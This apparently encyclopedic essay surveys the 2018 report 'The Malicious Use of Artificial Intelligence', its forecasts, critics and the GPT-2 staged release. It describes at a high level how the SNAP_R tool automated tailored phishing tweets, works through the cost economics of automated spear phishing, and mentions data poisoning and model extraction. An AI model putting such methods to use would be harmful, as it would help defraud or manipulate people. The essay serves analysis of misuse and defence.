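# "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence": the 2018 report on AI misuse

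## How the report came about and how it reasons

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (February 2018), is a 100-page report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, and on how researchers and policymakers could forecast, prevent and, where necessary, limit that harm. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions. By "malicious use" they meant, loosely, any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Others had already raised the danger, for instance in a US congressional hearing, and had studied particular scenarios such as the subversion of autonomous weapons, but the authors wanted to treat the subject as a whole.

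### From workshop to report

The report began with "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. According to the Cambridge centre, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The meeting ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it, so outsiders cannot tell who contributed which idea in the report.

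On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on neglected risks. The 36 listed participants, including 16 of the report's 26 authors, then split into groups, first to work through threats and scenarios and then to look for defences. A smaller group met the next day, agreed that a research agenda was needed and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable. That vote set the focus of the writing, though the report's appendix on the workshop gives no tally. Brundage, Avin and others wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to other experts. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, described the stage after the workshop as months of research.

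Eleven authors belonged to the two institutes whose researchers chaired the workshop. Both institutes specialised in risks to humanity's survival. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory, and Helen Toner was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Others came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a think tank), the security company Endgame, and several universities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, funded part of the work with a grant.

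Near its end, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledged "many disagreements" among its authors. It predicted that some would last until real attacks and defences supplied data, and argued that precautions should not wait for that. It did not say who disagreed with whom, or about what.

### What the report covers

The authors considered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, by February 2023. The University of Cambridge's publicity for the report, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, instead presented the forecasts as covering the next decade. The authors also considered only cases with an attacker, meaning a person or organisation that uses AI, or compromises someone else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. A government that spies on its dissidents counts as an attacker because the authors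 judged harm from the victim's point of view.

The report excludes accidents, unintended bias in algorithms, and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. It also excludes dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, as when developers cut corners on safety to beat a rival. Brundage and colleagues called the indirect and competitive dangers real and urgent, but left them for others to study.

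Anyone who scores the forecasts later has to respect these limits, so great but unintended damage by an AI system counts neither for nor against the report. Leaving out races between developers is a drawback, however, because competition affects how soon a new capability reaches the public, and the report's argument rests partly on how fast capabilities spread.

### Six properties and three conclusions

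The argument starts from six properties of AI that bear on security. One is that AI is *dual-use*, meaning the same system or knowledge can serve beneficial and harmful ends. Software that finds flaws in code, for example, can help people repair those flaws or exploit them. The authors doubted that researchers could avoid the problem simply by declining to build anything harmful.

AI systems are also commonly *efficient* and *scalable*, terms the report defines narrowly. An efficient system, once trained and deployed, does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. A scalable one can do many more instances of the task if someone gives it more computing power or makes copies of it. Facial recognition is both, since the owner of a trained system can run it on many camera feeds for far less than the wages of human analysts. This definition of efficiency leaves out training, which can be slow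 and expensive.

AI had already beaten the best human players at chess and Go, and the authors saw no reason in principle why it could not exceed human performance in most other tasks. AI can also increase an attacker's anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon, for example, need not be at the scene or look at the victim. New algorithms also spread quickly, with other groups often reproducing them within days or weeks, although computers and drones remained harder to get.

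The sixth property is that AI systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a machine-learning system misclassify it, such as a picture of a stop sign with a few altered pixels that a person would still read correctly. *Data poisoning* means corrupting the training data so that the system makes mistakes. Attackers can also exploit badly designed goals in autonomous systems.

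Brundage and colleagues drew three conclusions from these premises. The first is that existing threats will expand. Efficiency and rapid diffusion let more people carry out an attack, scalability lets each of them do so more often, and the two together make new targets worth attacking. Anonymity and distance may also add to the number of willing attackers, but the support for this is thin. The authors pointed out that military drone operators often develop post-traumatic stress, which suggests that watching a victim is painful. It does not show that the pain deters attackers, or that many more people would attack without it.

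The report bases its second conclusion, that new kinds of threat will appear, on AI's potential to exceed human abilities and on the new weaknesses that AI systems bring. Few people can imitate another person's voice convincingly, and no team could steer every drone in a large swarm by hand, but software might do both. Deploying AI also gives attackers a new target. If a single system controls many robots, one successful attack could make them all fail at once.

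In their third conclusion, the authors expected the typical attack to change in four ways. Attacks would become more effective, because AI systems are efficient and scalable and can exceed human ability. They would be more finely targeted, because efficient, scalable systems can also pick out victims. Anonymity would make them harder to attribute. More of them would exploit AI systems, because there would be more such systems to exploit. Dual use explains why nobody can remove the problem at the source, but the authors don't derive any of these four changes directly from it.

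For cyberattacks, later evidence fits the first conclusion better than the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had so far mainly accelerated or scaled up existing attack methods. It also warned that a recorded rise in attacks may partly reflect better detection.

### The spear-phishing case

The report's main example of an expanding threat is spear phishing. In ordinary phishing, an attacker sends the same deceptive message to many people to try to get money or information. In spear phishing, the attacker first studies the target and then writes a message that could have come from a friend, colleague or business contact. Tailored messages work better but take skilled labour, so attackers had to choose between scale and effectiveness.

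Brundage and colleagues cited Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, for this trade-off. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley asked why most internet users escape harm although they neglect basic precautions. He argued that an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs victims of well above average value, and that most users are not worth the effort because such victims are rare. By his figure, fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

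The reasoning comes down to the inequality *p* × *G* > *c*, which must hold for an attack to pay. Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain from a success and *c* is the cost per target. The smallest gain worth pursuing is therefore *c* divided by *p*. Suppose an attacker has a list of 1,000 people, of whom ten could each lose $10,000 and the other 990 could each lose $100. All the numbers in this example and its table are invented.

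| Method | Chance of success | Cost per target | Smallest gain that pays | Profit per rich target | Profit per ordinary target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 0.1% | $0.001 | $1 | about $10 | about $0.10 |
| Spear phishing by hand | 5% | $30 | $600 | $470 | −$25 |
| Automated spear phishing | 5% | $0.10 | $2 | $499.90 | $4.90 |

An attacker who writes each message by hand contacts only the ten rich people and makes $4,700 on average. Automation makes it profitable to write to all 1,000. Expected profit roughly doubles, to $9,850, but the expected number of victims rises from 0.5 to 50. Almost all the new victims are people whom no attacker would previously have bothered to research. The software doesn't have to write as well as a person, because at ten cents a message, ordinary targets remain profitable until the success rate falls to 0.1%, a fiftieth of the rate assumed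 for the human.

Researchers have since put measured costs into the same kind of calculation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researching a target and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while a fully automated email cost roughly four cents. The researchers assumed that each successful fraud yields $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money. On those assumptions, at US wages, expert manual phishing loses about $31 an hour and automated phishing earns about $66. These profit estimates are probably too high, because the calculation omits the time it takes to turn a click into cash and the 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing. When the cost of building the tool is included, an attacker needs about 10,200 targets to break even at Russian wages and the same conversion rate.

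In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from email to other cyberattacks. They observed that language models make mistakes that keep them out of many safety-critical jobs, but that a thief can tolerate. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the thief loses about a tenth of the takings.

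The weak point in this reasoning is *c*, which has to include every cost of the crime, not just the cost of writing the message. Herley returned to the subject in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) and argued that turning access into money is often the harder part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", who receive the stolen funds and pass them on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. In the invented example, a cash-out cost of $98 per victim would wipe out the profit on ordinary targets, however cheap the email. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) offers some support from a simulated scam campaign with 50 mule accounts. Lower costs and more contacts per day changed the campaign's pace and the scammer's earnings, but the supply of mules still limited the campaign. So cheap tailoring widens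 the pool of targets, but the number of victims need not grow in proportion.

### The condition about defences

Brundage and colleagues wrote that their three conclusions hold "absent the development of adequate defenses". They did not define "adequate", which makes the argument hard to refute, because a supporter can always credit the defences if attacks don't multiply.

The condition matters because defenders can use most of the same properties. A spam filter is efficient and scalable, and its makers can distribute an improvement to millions of users at once. Anonymity is more useful to attackers. The new weaknesses affect anyone who relies on AI, including a company that installs an AI-based filter.

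Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, worked out how much defence would be enough in a simple case. If an attacker must get past *n* independent defences, each of which fails with probability *p*, then the chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)*ᴺ*. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is about one in a thousand. If the number of attacks rises a millionfold, to five million, 17 more defences restore the old level of safety by the same formula. So few are needed because each new defence multiplies an attack's chance of success by *p*, while the total risk grows at most in proportion to the number of attacks.

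This is encouraging for large organisations, but if AI also improves the attacks so that each of the 27 defences fails 60% of the time, at least one of the five million attacks will almost certainly get through. Real defences are also not fully independent, and some targets have only a few. Lohn presented the model as a starting point for debate, not as a verdict on which side AI favours.

Two of the report's co-authors, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, took up the question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws, growing investment on both sides favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the caveat that the defender has to spend the money. An organisation that invests nothing loses ground to attackers who invest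 something.

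## What the report forecast in February 2018

Brundage and colleagues divided AI misuse into threats to digital, physical and political security. For each domain they listed possible attacks and wrote one or two short stories. They called these scenarios illustrations rather than "definitive forecasts" and gave no probabilities. Some might not be technically possible within five years, others might be possible but never happen, and a few were already happening on a small scale. Their actual predictions are in the analysis after the scenarios. Most describe a direction of change, such as more attacks by less skilled people, without a date or a number.

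### Digital security

Threats to digital security are attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems. The attacker reads data, alters it or stops the system from working.

In early 2018 the authors knew of no publicly documented AI-based attacks except those by "white hat" researchers, who attack systems to get their weaknesses fixed. The lack of other examples was weak evidence that criminals weren't using AI, because investigators often cannot tell whether a person, a simple script or a learning system produced a phishing email.

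To show that experts expected such attacks soon, Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, in which 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Cylance, which sold AI-based security products, had polled 100 attendees. Its *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) reported the weaker finding that 62% of them saw a "high possibility" that hackers "could" use AI offensively, though the subtitle said "will".

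An experiment on Twitter provided better evidence. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully (2016) described SNAP_R, a program they had built at the security company ZeroFox to automate spear phishing from start to finish. It grouped users by their profiles and activity and picked those who seemed likely to click or especially valuable as targets. It then searched each target's past tweets for a favourite topic and the hour when that person usually posted. A text generator wrote a tweet on that topic, and the program sent it to the target, with a link, during that hour.

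The program had two text generators. One was a Markov model, trained on the target's own tweets, that chose each word based on how often it followed the previous one. The other was a neural network, trained on phishing messages and more than two million tweets, that could keep track of earlier words in a sentence. Neither produced polished English, but Seymour and Tully argued that Twitter users tolerated bad grammar.

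They tried the program on 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. In their conference slides, Seymour and Tully gave a click rate of 17% after two hours and of between 30% and 66% after two days. The range is wide because only 27 clicks, or 30%, demonstrably came through Twitter, and automated programs may have made some of the others. The paper compared these rates with 5% to 14% for mass phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing, but those figures came from other researchers' studies. Clicking a link also doesn't mean that the person gave away a password.

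The two researchers also ran a two-hour contest between the program and a person. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks, a rate of about 25%. The program reached 819 and got 275, a rate of about 34%, so most of its lead came from volume. The person was pasting the same messages under different hashtags, so the contest is a poor test of whether software could match a careful human spear phisher. But it is a good illustration of Brundage's point, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, that AI performing below human level can still be dangerous if it is much more scalable than human labour.

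In the same Gizmodo article, Ilia Kolochenko, the head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, made the opposite forecast. He expected no substantial new digital risk from AI for at least five years, partly because developing AI took long and expensive investment that criminals usually could not afford. SNAP_R is a counterexample, because its neural network trained for five and a half days on a rented computer that cost 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total, not counting the researchers' time. Kolochenko's other argument was stronger. He said that criminals succeeded because organisations neglected basic security, and that machine learning only made the criminals faster. Brundage and colleagues agreed that most users were still vulnerable to simple attacks, such as those on unpatched software.

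"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that criminals and governments would adopt techniques that researchers had demonstrated. Software would write messages in the style of a victim's real contacts, and chatbots might later win people's trust in long conversations or pose as someone else on a video call. Systems trained on past software flaws would find new ones faster and help exploit them. Two co-authors, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, had already worked with colleagues on a program that learned to alter malware so that antivirus tools would miss it.

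The report also forecast that gangs that spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would automate their conversations with victims and the handling of payments. They would also rank targets by estimated wealth and willingness to pay. Companies' AI systems would become targets too, through data poisoning or *model extraction*, in which an attacker sends a system many inputs and works out its parameters from the outputs.

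One of the two digital stories is about ransomware called "WannaLaugh". In it, researchers use neural networks to improve fuzzing, which finds flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. For a year or two the method mainly makes large companies and some government systems safer. Then organised criminals in eastern Europe use it to keep finding new ways for their ransomware to break in. The ransomware mostly fails against up-to-date computers, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. Technology companies stop it by having healthy machines seek out infected ones and delete the ransomware remotely, but this wrecks millions more devices and knocks out heating and lighting systems.

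The report listed familiar defences against these attacks, including user training, rewards for people who report flaws, and AI that flags unusual activity on a network. It emphasised centralisation most, since a company such as Google can improve its spam filter with data from all its users. But a central system is a single point of failure, and attackers can buy antivirus software and study each update to learn what it misses. According to the report, there was little solid research on which defences worked best, and few people had tried to make AI-based defences robust against attackers who expect them.

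### Physical security

The physical domain covers physical attacks on people or infrastructure. The Islamic State (ISIS) and Hamas had both already used drones in attacks, but with human pilots rather than AI.

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), published five months after the report, traced how quickly the ISIS drone campaign grew. The group first killed with a drone in October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside one exploded and killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the spring of 2017 it was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria, using modified commercial drones. The death toll was small by the standards of that war. The New York Times reported in *Pentagon tests technology to fight ISIS drones* (2017) that the drones had killed more than a dozen Iraqi soldiers and wounded more than 50.

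Brundage and colleagues expected autonomy to make such attacks much larger, because one person could then launch many drones at once. Programs for detecting faces, planning routes and coordinating swarms were already freely available. Small groups would be able to carry out precise long-distance attacks that had previously required a state that could afford cruise missiles, and devices such as self-aiming rifles would let untrained individuals carry them out too. Attackers might also take over other people's machines, including driverless cars and service robots. All this depended on progress in robotics, and the authors noted that much of robotics had advanced far less than image recognition.

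"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" presents its physical-security scenario as an interim police report. A "SweepBot", a cleaning robot of the same make as those at a German ministry, enters the building's underground car park at night and follows the ministry's own robots inside. It cleans alongside them until it recognises the finance minister, approaches her and explodes, killing her. The assassin needs no special hardware apart from the bomb. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where someone bought it with cash. Several hundred robots of that make are sold around Berlin every week, and the police have no further leads.

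The authors predicted a growing gap between attack and defence in physical security, because defences are expensive and attacks can happen anywhere. An airport or a military base can pay for radar, nets and interceptors, many of which need people to run them, but a street market cannot. Google can filter spam before it reaches an inbox, but no company is similarly placed to stop a drone before it reaches its victim. Much of the world's population also lives in places too poor to deploy such defences widely.

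The US military's experience supported the report. The Pentagon had started a $700 million programme to counter drones. The New York Times described a contest in New Mexico in which ten systems, four of them lasers, tried to bring down 30 drones from more than 250 yards away. The agency in charge concluded that most technologies were "still immature."

Yet the ISIS drone campaign shrank fast. Rassler counted seven reported drone sightings in September 2017. By then ISIS had lost Mosul, and American forces had bombed its launch sites and workshops and killed some of its engineers. Brundage and colleagues raised a similar possibility for peacetime, suggesting that detecting plots early might cost less than shielding every possible target. Early detection works better against an organisation with workshops and suppliers than against a lone attacker, and lone attackers were among their greatest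 concerns.

Drone manufacturers looked like a promising point of control because there were few of them. The Chinese company DJI held about 70% of the world market for consumer drones. A government could require a handful of firms to make their drones harder to hack or tamper with, and the firms could program drones to avoid areas such as the airspace around airports. Nobody had comparable leverage over AI software, which anyone could copy. The authors warned that this leverage might weaken as more companies entered the market. They also suggested controls on sellers, like those on guns, and noted that many countries already restricted access to explosives.

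ISIS showed how hard such controls would be to enforce. Its drones and related parts came from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. When the coalition tried to make all of Mosul a no-fly zone for commercial drones, the group reportedly found workarounds, though Rassler was unsure whether they worked.

### Political security

The report's definition of political security is the broadest of its three security definitions. It covers a society's ability to hold truthful, free and productive discussions about public matters, and to carry out just and beneficial policies by legitimate means. The report covers three main uses of AI against political security: surveillance, persuasion and deception.

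The report's evidence on persuasion was mixed. Automated accounts, or bots, had tried to sway opinion during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election, but people controlled many of them by hand and the rest used very simple automation. Brundage and colleagues wrote that bot campaigns had demonstrably influenced political beliefs, but a few lines later they wrote that it was unclear how far bots succeeded in shaping public opinion. They were more confident that bots helped spread false news. They also cited an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of more than half a million users and modestly changed the emotional tone of their posts.

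"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" forecast that propaganda would become more personal. Public social media profiles already predicted aspects of personality reasonably well, so AI might choose the message and timing most likely to sway a particular voter or potential terrorist recruit. Bots might also flood a channel with so much false or distracting material that people could no longer find reliable information. According to the report, even a campaign that persuaded nobody could help groups that thrive on distrust, if it made people trust online information less.

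In early 2018, a recording could still settle most arguments about what had happened. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" judged that the technology for recording and authenticating events was ahead of the technology for faking them, but forecast that this lead would shrink. It warned that politicians would then appear in convincing videos saying things they had never said, and that guilty people could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

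An early case of AI misuse came to light in December 2017, while the report was being written. Journalists at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, came across a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who had used machine learning to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), a forum devoted to the technique had nearly 90,000 subscribers by 7 February 2018, when Reddit closed it. Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms had banned such videos within the previous week.

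Brundage and colleagues treated the episode as an early sign that people would no longer be able to trust what they see, and as proof that platforms matter. They thought the bans had probably slowed the tool's spread, at least among less sophisticated users. They offered no measurements, and Vice found that the software was still easy to get and that its users were already regrouping elsewhere. The authors also read the case mainly as a warning about political evidence, although its first victims were people who appeared in sexual videos without their consent, a harm that none of the report's listed scenarios covers.

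The authors argued that authoritarian governments stood to gain most from AI. Like the argument about spear phishing, this one rests on the cost of labour. Many such governments could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford enough people to go through it. AI could pick out the few video clips worth an agent's time, or map a network of dissidents to find its likely leaders. These governments also face fewer legal limits on filtering what people read, and they benefit if citizens stop believing that anything is objectively true. In democracies, private companies hold many of the same tools for ranking and hiding content, and the state has less power to direct them.

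The story for this domain follows a man called Avinash, who is angry about corruption. He posts rants online, buys materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs, and plans a speech in a park. The police detain him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him, and an officer tells him that he cannot argue with 99.9% accuracy. But a system with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If one person in 100,000 is a real threat and the system wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag about 100 innocent people for every real threat.

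The authors acknowledged that social media had helped protesters in Egypt and Ukraine as well as the officials watching them. But most of the defences they listed suit democracies, such as software that detects forgeries, cryptographic proof that a video is authentic, better education, and limits on how fast an account can post. They offered much less to people whose own government is the attacker, a problem they called "even more daunting".

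### The balance between attack and defence

The strategic analysis covers a later period than the scenarios, starting five or more years after publication. The authors assumed that by then attackers would be using AI widely and defenders would have responded, but both sides would still need people. They thought it impossible to predict the long-term outcome with confidence and instead examined what would decide it in different cases.

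Brundage and colleagues expected defences to prevail where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and fits people's existing incentives. A software company that uses AI to find flaws in its own products before criminals do meets all three conditions, because it knows what to do, can act alone and protects its own reputation. The third condition often isn't met for household devices connected to the internet. When criminals use thousands of hijacked, badly secured cameras to knock a website offline, the harm falls on the website's owner, who can do nothing about the cameras. They thought regulation might be needed to correct such incentives.

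The report also expected people to be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking. Engineers can fix a flaw in a program and send the fix to every copy, but nobody can do that with human gullibility, and the report noted that even cybersecurity experts fall for well-targeted emails. It predicted that governments would most readily weaponize the attacks that proved hardest to stop. If investigators also kept struggling to identify and punish attackers, the result could be constant small and medium-sized attacks that erode trust within and between societies.

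The authors expected protection to be uneven. Governments and large companies have the most to lose and can pay for new defences early, so the authors thought the most catastrophic attacks, such as one on a facility holding weapons of mass destruction, were also the least likely. Small firms, poor states and individuals would remain exposed unless someone built protection into the products they already use. Large technology companies could do this cheaply, as they had with spam filters, but they would gain still more data and power, and their customers would depend on them more. Non-profit developers such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, might also provide this protection.

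The authors did not expect a lasting balance between rival states, or between criminals and the police, because there are too many ways to attack and the technology changes too fast. They added that inventions unrelated to AI might in the end matter more than anything they had considered.

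## The recommendations, the reception and the dispute over publishing, 2018 to 2021

Brundage and colleagues offered four broad recommendations and a long list of research questions. They avoided detailed technical or policy proposals, which they thought might be unworkable at that early stage. Most of the later argument was about one group of questions, on whether AI researchers should sometimes publish less.

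### Four recommendations and four research areas

The authors made four recommendations. First, policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent misuse, and should not impede research unless the benefits of doing so justify it. Second, AI researchers should take dual use seriously, let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. Third, the field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. Participants in the Oxford workshop thought *red teaming*, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, was clearly worth borrowing. Fourth, the discussion should include more kinds of people, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

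The first two recommendations respond to a vicious circle that worried workshop participants. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear bad rules, lost funding or a damaged reputation may then avoid talking about misuse, which leaves policymakers no better informed.

The four research areas were learning from cybersecurity, exploring different degrees of openness, promoting a culture of responsibility, and developing technical and policy solutions. Some of the ideas within them were modest, such as ethics teaching for AI developers and cash rewards for people who report flaws in AI systems. Others would need new technology or new law, such as chips that prevent anyone from copying a trained model, a public register of the world's computing power, or a "Blade Runner law" requiring software to identify itself as non-human.

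### Three ways to share less

In 2018 machine-learning researchers normally put their papers online, often with source code. Brundage and colleagues saw clear benefits in this, but thought that sharing every new capability by default also gave attackers better tools. They described three possible alternatives.

*Pre-publication risk assessment* means judging what harm a result could do if it became widely available, and deciding how much of it to publish. Computer security researchers already did this, and might publish a proof that a flaw exists but not a working tool for exploiting it. The authors' example from AI was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would help both fraudsters and people testing a company's defences. They imagined institutions that would hold such work back until safeguards were ready, while still crediting the researchers for being first. They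 also asked whether this was premature, because nobody yet knew which research mattered most for security.

A diagram in the report shows the skill needed to reproduce a result falling as researchers share more. The levels of sharing run from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program), to source code, trained models and tutorials. People who have only a vague description must redo much of the research, but with a trained model and a tutorial they can start almost at once. The diagram has no measurements, and the authors asked whether anyone could work out how much skill each step saves. In the text, they added computing power as a second barrier and acknowledged that both barriers also slow down legitimate work.

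*Central access licensing* means letting people use a capability through a provider's servers without giving them the underlying system. Companies already sold image recognition this way. The provider can limit how fast customers use the service, forbid malicious use in the contract, and charge for each use, which raises an attacker's cost per target. Charging alone would probably do little to deter attackers. In the invented spear-phishing example given earlier, an automated message to an ordinary target earned $4.90 on average, so the fee would have to reach almost five dollars per message to make the attack unprofitable, and few honest users would pay that much.

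The authors saw other problems with central access. Attackers might reconstruct a model from its answers, and well-meaning researchers would lose the chance to examine it. Central access would also concentrate power in the companies that run the servers. Some workshop participants considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI, but that was outside the report's scope.

The third option was to share hazardous capabilities, such as those useful for automated hacking, only with trusted organisations. These organisations might have to show that they had good security and accept inspections. They would study the capability together and publish it if they found no harm in doing so. The proposal followed the example of groups in which companies exchange information about cyberattacks.

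Brundage and colleagues posed most of this as questions and said they wanted to start a discussion, not to propose a specific solution. They warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial, and wanted anyone who adopted new restrictions to explain why publicly. They expected restrictions to work mainly against less capable attackers, since well-resourced ones could steal code through espionage. But near the end of the report they urged people to start "experimenting with novel openness models" where appropriate, without waiting for events to settle disagreements, which gave readers some reason to treat the questions as proposals.

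### The reception

Some of the press coverage was far more lurid than the report. Cafolla (2018), in *A new report details how AI could destroy all of humanity*, promised readers of the magazine Dazed "100 pages about how you're going to die". The report made no such forecast. Vanian (2018), in *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, was calmer than the headline and told Fortune's readers that Brundage and colleagues were not worried about robots taking over. Hood's story for the news agency AFP, *Top experts warn against 'malicious use' of AI* (2018), opened with dictators, criminals and terrorists. Vice gave more space to remedies. It reported that the makers of deepfakes had adapted a free software library from Google, and mentioned central access licensing as a way to keep such technology from people who would misuse it.

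The authors' institutions emphasised different things. The University of Cambridge encouraged the alarm by warning of a "clear and present danger". One co-author said on a podcast, The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 5.12.18* (2018), that the group had wanted a pragmatic report that focused more on policy than mainstream coverage of AI did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) concentrated on the insecurity of ordinary computers, which it considered a poor platform for important AI systems, and did not mention publishing less. But OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018) listed pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing among "potential solutions", a firmer position than that of the report, which had posed questions.

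Brundage gave a narrower example in Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018). He suggested that researchers who found a way to fool the software in driverless cars might first tell those affected, as computer security researchers do. AI researchers had not yet seriously discussed such a norm.

Security specialists raised several objections in SecurityWeek's *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*. Thomas Dullien, a mathematician at Google, had tweeted that nobody can tell in advance whether research is dual-use, and that researchers can usually choose only between useful and useless work. This is a serious problem for assessing research before publication, and the 2018 report had itself raised the question of whether anyone could confidently predict which capabilities were ripe for abuse. Steve Grobman, McAfee's chief technology officer, thought it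 better to study how attackers could use AI than to try to limit progress. Andy Patel of F-Secure expected little to change in the end, because defenders would have the same tools as attackers for finding software flaws.

Joshua Saxe of Sophos complained that the report left out the use of machine learning to identify people in anonymised data. But another of his examples supports the report's case for assessing risks before publication. Stanford researchers had released an algorithm for inferring sexual orientation from photographs. Critics warned that authoritarian governments could use it against gay people, but Saxe said nobody heard these warnings until after the release. An assessment might have raised the issue in time.

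The openness proposals also worried Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In E-Commerce Times' *AI's Malicious Potential Front and Center in New Report*, Castro said the proposals could slow AI development and would abandon a successful model of innovation. He added that few people were trying to use AI for bad purposes. That is weak reassurance if AI lets each of them attack many more victims. Peter Eckersley, a co-author from the EFF, argued in the same article that some precautions take years to put in place, so people have to start them before a technology is widely used.

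The writer Kenan Malik thought the remedies could be as troubling as the threats. In *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence*, Malik (2018) welcomed the report's focus on near-term technology but thought that several of its dangers were not really about AI. If a robot can carry a bomb up to a finance minister, he argued, so can a person, and the failure is in security. He also noted that people had grown more sceptical of photographs after 30 years of Photoshop, and blamed false news more on social divisions than on technology. He asked whether a society that restricted research findings to a select few might itself become a kind of dystopia.

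*What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), a commentary on the technology site GigaOm, probably made the most damaging criticism. Security professionals define risk as probability combined with impact, but the report mostly went no further than calling threats "plausible". Tim Hwang, who had attended the workshop, raised a similar point with Brundage on the Y Combinator podcast, saying that the hard part was telling what people could do with AI from what they were likely to do. Brundage agreed that forecasters needed some humility. The lack of risk estimates matters most for the openness proposals, because holding back research has definite drawbacks, and nobody can weigh them against a danger of unknown size.

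The GigaOm piece also alleged that three of the four recommendations were requests for more priority, and perhaps more money, for AI research. This is unfair, because none of the recommendations mentions funding, although the authors wrote elsewhere that extra money would help.

### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018, about seven weeks after the report. The Charter predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, but this doesn't prove the report led to the Charter. OpenAI had said in February that it had spent two years working on its internal policies.

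The first prominent test came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing. Brundage had by then moved to OpenAI, and he, Clark and Amodei helped write both the announcement and the 2018 report. Their involvement in both is the clearest link between the report and a decision to publish less.

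OpenAI then adopted a *staged release*, which means publishing a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, while watching for misuse. The number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, is a rough measure of its size.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

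Many researchers objected. Some thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and others complained that outsiders could not check its results. Hugh Zhang, in *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), used the Photoshop comparison to argue for release. Zhang thought society had coped with doctored photographs because everyone knew the software existed, and would cope with generated text too if people could try the model themselves.

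The restriction was also hard to maintain. In August 2019 two recent computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They got much of what they needed from OpenAI's paper. OpenAI's release fell partway along the line in the report's diagram, and the skill and computing still needed to reproduce the model prevented others from releasing a version for about six months.

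OpenAI assessed the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), whose authors included Brundage and Clark. They reported useful applications and "minimal evidence of planned misuse", which helped persuade OpenAI to release the full model. They believed staged release mainly affected attackers of low and moderate ability, much as the 2018 report had predicted for restrictions in general.

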